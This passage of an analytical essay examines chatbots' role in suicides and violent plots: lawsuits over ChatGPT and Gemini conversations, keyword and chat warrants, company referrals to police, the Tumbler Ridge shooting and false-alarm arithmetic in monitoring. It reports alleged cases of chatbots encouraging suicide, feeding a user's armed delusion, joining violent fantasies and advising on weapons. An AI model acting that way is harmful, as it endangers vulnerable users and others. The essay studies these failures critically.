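The 100 referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but perhaps not by much. A friend worried enough to suggest a helpline 100 times would probably have told somebody. People may also learn to ignore a helpline number that keeps appearing, as some Pornhub users seem to have done, especially if the chatbot then continues the conversation.

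Whether search would have given Adam the same information is a separate question from whether it would have given him the same encouragement. Audits of search engines found methods of suicide easy to find long before ChatGPT existed, so the information would probably have taken him little longer to get. But a short delay matters more here than in the Las Vegas case, because a suicidal crisis can pass within hours, while Livelsberger had days to make up for a lost evening.

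The closest substitute for the chatbot's encouragement is a pro-suicide forum, which a search engine can help someone find. A teenager has to find the forum, join it and wait for strangers to answer. This teenager already used ChatGPT for homework, and it replied at once, at any hour. Its replies could also draw on what he had told it about his worries over months of conversation. Some people would have found a forum anyway, but for those who would never have looked for one, the chatbot may have supplied encouragement they would not otherwise have had.

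Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California courts in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, say he talked to ChatGPT for more than four hours on the night he died, and it encouraged him for most of that time before giving him a crisis number. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards support.

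Ingram recounts that on September 29, 2025, Jonathan Gavalas, aged 36, drove an hour and a half from his home in Florida to a storage facility. In a lawsuit against Google, his father alleges that the company's chatbot, Gemini, had drawn his son into a delusion and sent him there, armed, on an imaginary mission near Miami's airport. No attack occurred, and Gavalas took his own life a few days later. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times.

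If the father's account is right, the danger came from what the chatbot brought up. By that account, Gavalas wasn't trying to obtain dangerous information, so making it harder to find would not have protected him. In the Beijing experiment too, easy access had almost no effect without encouragement.

All of these accounts are selective. Families' lawyers quote the worst passages from conversations that run to thousands of messages, and companies quote the referrals to helplines. Reading a whole conversation would help to show which account is fairer, but it would not show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

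### Why cases can't give a rate

Counting cases can't show whether chatbots are making attacks more common. Databases like Broekaert and Webber's include only plots that involved AI, so they don't show whether the total number of plots has changed. Suppose that 40 people a year plan an attack, and that the share of the population who use chatbots rises from 5% to 30%. If plotters use chatbots as often as everyone else, the number of plotters who use them will rise from two to 12, even if chatbots have no effect on violence. The rise in internet use among British terrorists before 2014 may likewise have reflected rising use in the general population.

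Chat logs also survive where other research does not. An account may keep months of dated conversations in full sentences, while reading a manual in a library or talking with a friend leaves nothing for the police to find. Journalists also have more reason to mention ChatGPT in a headline than Google. Both the surviving logs and the headlines make chatbots look more important than they were. But case reports can also miss chatbot use, since someone who runs an open-weight model at home and deletes the files may leave no trace.

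The largest gap in the case reports is people who never did anything. If a chatbot refuses to help someone with a passing wish to hurt others, and he gives up, no police officer or reporter will hear of it. The same is true if it persuades a suicidal person to call a friend. Readers also can't tell from the reports which attackers would have given up after three tedious searches. The argument for friction is about these two groups.

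Investigators could make individual cases more informative by publishing a full timeline of the suspect's searches, videos and chats, described in general terms. Readers could then see whether the suspect went to a chatbot first or after a search had failed, and what he did after a refusal. The Las Vegas police had both search and chat records.

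## Monitoring records: what searches and chats reveal, and who acts on them

A company usually learns more about what people are doing when they use its chatbot instead of a search engine, so monitoring should become stronger. But if they run an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer learns nothing. Even a good record helps only if somebody acts on it. Before the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, OpenAI had read some of the shooter's conversations and banned her account, but did not call the police.

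### What each record holds

The woman with the broken washing machine would leave a search log of a few short queries, a model number and the pages she clicked on. A reader could guess that she was repairing a machine, but not whether she succeeded. Her chat log would show what she wanted, what she had tried and how far she had got, because it would contain the photograph, her question about the humming motor and perhaps a message saying that the drum was turning again.

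A search for the name of a chemical looks the same whether it comes from a farmer, a novelist or a bomber. People often tell a chatbot their purpose, because they get better answers that way. But someone planning an attack may lie and claim to be writing a novel. A chat therefore gives a reviewer more information than a search does, though the reviewer may misread some of it.

A chatbot message may therefore be more likely than a search query to attract attention, though nobody seems to have measured how often either does. The cases suggest a difference in who looks first. In the search cases below, police went to Google after a crime, while OpenAI examines conversations on its own initiative, before anyone has been hurt.

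### Keyword warrants

Police usually have a suspect before they ask a judge for a warrant, but with a reverse keyword warrant they start with a search term and ask a company who typed it.

In August 2020, a house fire in Denver killed five people. A neighbour's camera had filmed three masked people with what looked like a gas canister, but after two months and at least 23 warrants, police had no suspects. They reasoned that the arsonists had probably looked up the address, so they sought another warrant, for Google's records of searches for it. According to Justice Hood (2023) in *People v. Seymour*, Google refused two versions on privacy grounds before accepting a third, which asked for anonymised results. Google found 61 searches by eight accounts in the 15 days before the fire. Police obtained the names behind the five accounts in Colorado, ruled out two people, one of them a relative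 of the victims, and eventually charged three suspects with murder.

The Colorado Supreme Court held that the state's constitution protects the privacy of people's search histories. It assumed, without deciding, that the warrant was defective because police had no grounds to suspect each searcher individually, but it allowed the evidence because police had acted in good faith. Justice Márquez objected in her dissent that such warrants let police "rummage through the private search histories of a billion individuals", according to the Denver Gazette.

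In December 2025, Pennsylvania's highest court ruled on a similar warrant in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*. State police investigating a rape in 2016 had asked Google who had searched for the victim's name or address in the previous week. They had the attacker's DNA, but it matched nobody on record, according to Criminal Legal News' *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court*. Under the lead opinion, which lacked a majority, the average user has no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected internet searches. Chief Justice Todd (2025), in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, would have upheld the warrant without deciding that question. She thought the attacker had probably used Google to plan the crime, because the house was remote and the victim's husband was working that night. Justice Donohue (2025) dissented, arguing that Google users do have a reasonable expectation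 of privacy.

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that police carry out a search when they obtain even a few hours of phone location data from a technology company. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that the ruling could also change the law on keyword warrants, because it weakens the doctrine that people lose their right to privacy in information they share with a company.

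Keyword warrants worked in these cases because very few people had a reason to search for one particular house. They are less useful for finding someone who researched a weapon than someone who researched a victim. A warrant for everyone who had looked up a common chemical could return thousands of students and farmers, and police would have little basis for choosing among them.

### Warrants for chats

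The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data came to light in October 2025. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, explains that US investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. To find out who he was, investigators asked OpenAI whose account these came from, and OpenAI sent a spreadsheet of data. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, the prompts seemed to have nothing to do with the alleged crimes.

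Pfefferkorn thought this warrant was properly limited. Two unusual prompts and their long replies would almost certainly match only one account, while a search for a street address could come from a party guest or a pizza delivery driver. But the investigators had the exact text only because the suspect had shared it. No investigator could guess the wording of a whole conversation the way the Denver police could guess what an arsonist would type into Google.

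A company could search its records by meaning instead of exact wording. Pfefferkorn asked what OpenAI was able to search for. She also asked how it would treat a warrant that matched many users, since its policy required police to identify an account unambiguously. For now, chat logs are probably harder to use than search logs for finding an unknown suspect, but much more revealing about a known one. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes a case in which the FBI already had a suspect and obtained the prompts he had allegedly used to make more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he knew.

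OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. Pfefferkorn thought this was remarkably few for a service with about 800 million weekly users. She expected the number to rise as investigators learned what the company could provide.

### When companies call the police

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that when it detected users who were planning to harm others, a small team reviewed their conversations and could ban their accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI might tell the police. It did not report self-harm cases to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

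OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company reviews conversations. Automated systems flag those that show signs of danger, and trained staff then read them in context, including patterns over time. Staff can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

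Reviewers can only act on what they have time to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. To judge the figure, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the reviewers read, how often the police found a real danger, and how many attackers the company missed. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, and it may include some of this information.

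Anthropic has also reported users to police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals within six weeks, one over alleged threats against the company's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either referral.

Companies also publish misuse reports about accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-generated social media posts led to a much larger operation, with a fake think tank and copied academic work. Chat records can therefore help expose an organised group whose members might look harmless individually. But the company chooses which cases to publish and can't describe those it missed, so misuse reports, like police case reports, show what can happen but not how often.

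### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school, and took her own life.

OpenAI's software flagged the suspected shooter's ChatGPT account the June before the shooting. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that the chats described gun violence and staff discussed whether to contact Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but told the police only after the shooting. About two weeks later, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" when it reviewed the account.

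British Columbia disputes that this was a reasonable judgement, and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. If it is true, the staff closest to the evidence thought it was serious enough to report, and the failure was the leaders' decision not to call the police rather than a failure to detect the threat.

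After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report that ChatGPT also joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If that report is accurate, some of these conversations probably took place on the second account, since OpenAI had closed the first eight months before the attack. A ban without a referral may even make a person harder to watch, because reviewers who see the new account don't know about the old one.

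The province says a single phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting, as Owen (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. That is possible, but it is hard to say how likely. If OpenAI's account is right, the police would have learned about a disturbing teenager but not a date or a target. They might have visited her home and asked about guns, or they might have filed the report away without acting on it. Much depends on what she had written, and OpenAI has refused to give the province her chat history, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

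O'Leary said OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible in the months before her letter. Reviewers could now refer someone who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and under these rules OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. The company did not answer Global News's question about exactly when the changes took effect. The date matters because OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had banned under the old ones. O'Leary did not mention any such review.

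The old test suited this case poorly because someone eight months away from an attack is not an imminent danger, even though eight months gives police or family plenty of time to intervene. OpenAI's current rules still require an imminent and credible risk, but they let reviewers infer it from less evidence.

O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports OpenAI's October announcement that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, even when the information is available elsewhere online. ChatGPT will also be more cautious with users whose recent chats show warning signs, and OpenAI plans to let it end conversations that fixate on violence. After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI had defended ChatGPT's answers partly by saying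 the information was already public. The company now seems to accept that repeating public information can add to the risk, at least for some topics and users.

### A thousand false alarms for each plotter

In June 2025, before the shooting, reviewers had to pick out the account that mattered from all the others that looked alarming. That was harder than it seems in hindsight, because most people who write about violence never hurt anyone.

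Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every million users is planning an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of these plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it will almost always flag the one plotter, along with about 1,000 harmless people. A flagged user therefore has only about a 0.1% chance of being a plotter, even though this detector is far more accurate than any real one is likely to be.

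The numbers become unmanageable for a service as large as ChatGPT. The table applies the same rates to 800 million users and adds a human review, in which reviewers keep 95% of the real plotters flagged and dismiss 99% of the false alarms.

| | Plotters | Harmless people |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 800 | about 800 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 792 | about 800,000 |
| Left after human review | 752 | about 8,000 |

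Reading the flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take more than 130,000 hours, or a week's work for over 3,000 people. Even with a review this accurate, reviewers would refer more than ten harmless people to the police for each plotter. If they demanded stronger evidence, they could refer fewer than 8,000 harmless people, but they would also miss more of the 752 plotters. OpenAI made this trade-off when it loosened its criteria, and nobody outside the company can tell how it now balances the two errors without better figures.

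Better evidence about each person helps more than a slightly better detector. If one in 1,000 people in a group is a plotter, the same detector raises only about one false alarm for each correct one. A chat log can sometimes narrow the suspects to such a group, for instance when a user names a victim, asks about a weapon and returns a week later to report progress. Reviewers could rarely learn as much from a search log. The Denver police narrowed their suspects by starting from a crime that had already happened and an address that few people had looked up.

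How many false alarms are tolerable also depends on the response to each one. If ChatGPT becomes more cautious or suggests a helpline, 1,000 mistakes may do little harm, but if armed police arrive at 1,000 homes, they will frighten many innocent people and might injure some. It makes sense to respond mildly to weak evidence and involve the police only when the evidence is much stronger, but the evidence about someone like the Tumbler Ridge shooter may fall in between.

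The numbers are very different for self-harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the estimate is right, the detector in the example would flag about 1,485 people at risk in every million users and about 1,000 who were not, so most of its alarms would be correct. But OpenAI's estimate also depends on software to interpret what people write, and people who show explicit signs of intent may not act on it.

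So monitoring can find people at risk of suicide far more easily than it can find plotters. But reporting a million people a week to the police would be impossible and cruel. Many of them presumably talk to a chatbot because they don't want anybody else to know, and some would stop if they thought an officer might come to their door. Offering help in the conversation, or contacting somebody the user chose in advance, seems better. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults name such a contact.

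### Safety and privacy

The safety argument for monitoring is strongest when a company already knows something alarming. OpenAI learned about the Tumbler Ridge shooter from her own messages, without needing to spy on anyone else. It judged the messages bad enough for a ban but kept the information to itself. A teacher who had read them would probably have told somebody.

The main privacy objection is that, to find one account like hers, a company has to scan the conversations of hundreds of millions of other people, some of whom are writing about an illness, a divorce or an abortion. Pfefferkorn asked whether OpenAI would resist warrants aimed at protesters or at people seeking abortions. A system that can find plotters can also find those groups, and a government may later want to use it that way. The studies of Wikipedia and Google searches suggested that fear of surveillance also deters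 lawful reading.

Legal protections are also uneven. Police need a warrant to demand the contents of someone's chats, and a judge can refuse it. But the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it doesn't stop a company from reading its customers' messages and reporting them to the police. In Denver, the people who had searched for the address were protected only because Google chose to resist. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, by the legal scholar Michael Geist (2026), responds to Canada's pressure on OpenAI by calling for openness about what companies do instead of more reports to the police. Openness would help in either case, because the public can't judge a company's threshold for reporting without knowing what it is.

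A company could also keep less user data. Google stopped storing users' location history on its servers, so police can no longer get it from Google. If OpenAI did the same with chats, it would protect innocent users from overbroad warrants, but its reviewers would find it harder to notice a danger that emerges over several months.

Users can avoid human review by running an open-weight model at home. The best of these models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so a careful attacker gives up little by switching. Stricter monitoring of commercial chatbots gives such a person another reason to switch, and mostly catches people who don't think about being watched or don't care. Some of those people are still dangerous, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who went back to the company that had already banned her.
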